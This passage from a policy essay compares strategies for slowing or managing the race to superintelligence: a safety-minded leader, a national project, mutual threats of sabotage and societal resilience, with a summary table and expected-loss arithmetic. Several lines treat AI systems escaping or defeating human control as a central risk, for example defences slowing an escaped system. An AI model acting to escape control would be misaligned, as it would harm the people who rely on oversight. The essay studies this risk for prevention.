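Amodei also defends a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a safety-minded company stays at or near the front of the race. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices. When these recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company, but concedes that leading also speeds up the field.

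The main objection is that even a careful developer adds to the competition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic's own best practices are still woefully inadequate. According to Albergotti, the commentator Liron Shapira said in a debate that if Anthropic builds AI despite its fears, it seems acceptable for anyone to build it.

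In the national version, the US government develops advanced AI first and then uses it to control development elsewhere. Barnett and Scher oppose this, but they say a single central project could apply safeguards everywhere at once and would give fewer people access to dangerous models. They rate the risk of misuse as low and the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high.

A large American lead in AI could provoke an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens if rivals fear that AI will let the United States permanently overpower them. They think it is far from clear that AI could do this, but a government that feared it might accept even some risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Leaving the work to private companies may not ease that fear, because Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American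 state power.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival and set up a severe penalty for breaking that promise. But if AI made the country vastly richer and stronger, that penalty might no longer matter. New leaders could also abandon the promise, or the current ones could change their minds once they had the power. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure that such dominance is possible, because a modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war.

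A leader doesn't need a warning sign to start, but it probably needs one to decide when to pause. Its lead helps safety because it can pause for a while without losing first place, so it has to recognise when the danger justifies using up that lead. Barnett and Scher list when to do this among the unanswered research questions about a national project.

### Threatening sabotage

Countries might also slow one another down without an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), under the name *mutual assured AI malfunction*. As Barnett and Scher describe it, each country threatens to interfere with any rival project that could upset the balance of power. If the threat is believable, countries may not have to carry it out.

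This strategy needs less trust than a treaty. Governments also don't have to agree that AI could escape control, because fear of a rival's power is enough to make them act. They would treat the rival's progress as the warning sign and act on intelligence reports instead of waiting for an accident.

Threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects works only while countries can see and reach one another's projects. Today, frontier training requires thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. Security must also be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival government, and that balance seems hard to maintain for long. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high but want more research on the idea. According to Patell and Guest, experts differ dramatically on how likely countries are to attack to stop a rival's AI.

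### Making harm easier to survive

The last strategy is to strengthen society's defences. In July, Altman suggested that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In 2023, the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed a broader version called *defensive acceleration*, which means investing heavily in technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

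Repairing a hospital's software or detecting a new disease early is useful even if AI turns out to be harmless, so people can support such defences without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this strategy, because attacking with some technologies, especially biological weapons, seems much easier than defending against them. They also expect companies to release very capable models for anyone to download, which would put more people in a position to attack. Defences might slow an AI system that had escaped human control, but few people would want to rely on them if the system was much more capable than its opponents.

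### The strategies side by side

| Strategy | Evidence needed first | Who must act | If no signal comes | Cost if the danger is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a warning sign | A sign that decision-makers accept | Developers or governments, quickly | Development continues, whether or not it is safe | Testing, and a pause after each false alarm |
| Early halt | None beyond what its advocates already cite | Governments of all countries able to develop frontier AI | The halt continues until researchers can show it is safe to restart | Years or decades without the benefits of better AI |
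| Standing controls on pace | Enough concern to pass a law or reach an agreement | Lawmakers, or developers together | The controls still apply | Delays to each generation of models, and the cost of audits |
| Keeping a careful developer in front | Little at first, but a sign of when to slow down | One company or government | The leader keeps racing | A faster race, and more power in fewer hands |
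| Threat of sabotage | Intelligence about rivals' projects | Rival governments | The threat holds while projects stay visible and vulnerable | Slower AI and a greater risk of war |
| Resilience | None specific to AI | Utilities, hospitals, software makers and health agencies | The defences still help | Fairly low, since they also protect against other threats |

### Which strategies combine

A government could prepare a halt in advance and use it only after a warning sign. In the earlier calculation, the expected loss from waiting is about 90 if each of the six links holds 70 per cent of the time. If preparation raised both the chance that decision-makers stop and the chance that rivals join them from 70 to 95 per cent, the expected loss would fall to about 81. That reduction of about 9 is almost half the loss that a pause itself would cause.

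Resilience could matter more when the links are weak, because it helps even if nobody stops. If it halved the loss from a disaster, the total loss from waiting would fall from 90 to about 46, or to about 41 with the preparation as well. That is still twice the loss from stopping now, and halving the loss is an optimistic assumption for anything as bad as losing control of AI.

Controls on pace would also make a warning more useful. If a new model isn't allowed to help build its successor for 90 days, testers have 90 days to find out whether it misbehaves, and a company that needs ten days to decide on a pause is more likely to act in time. But the wait wouldn't help testers who don't know what to look for.

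Some of the other strategies conflict with each other. A country that relies on the threat of sabotage needs access to its rivals' projects, while a company trying to protect a dangerous model from theft wants to keep everyone out. A leader that extends its advantage to make time for safety work may alarm the countries whose cooperation it needs for a slowdown. Amodei proposes that China coordinate on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips. Both parts follow from his reasoning about the lead, but Chinese state media interpreted the plan as an attempt to hold China back.
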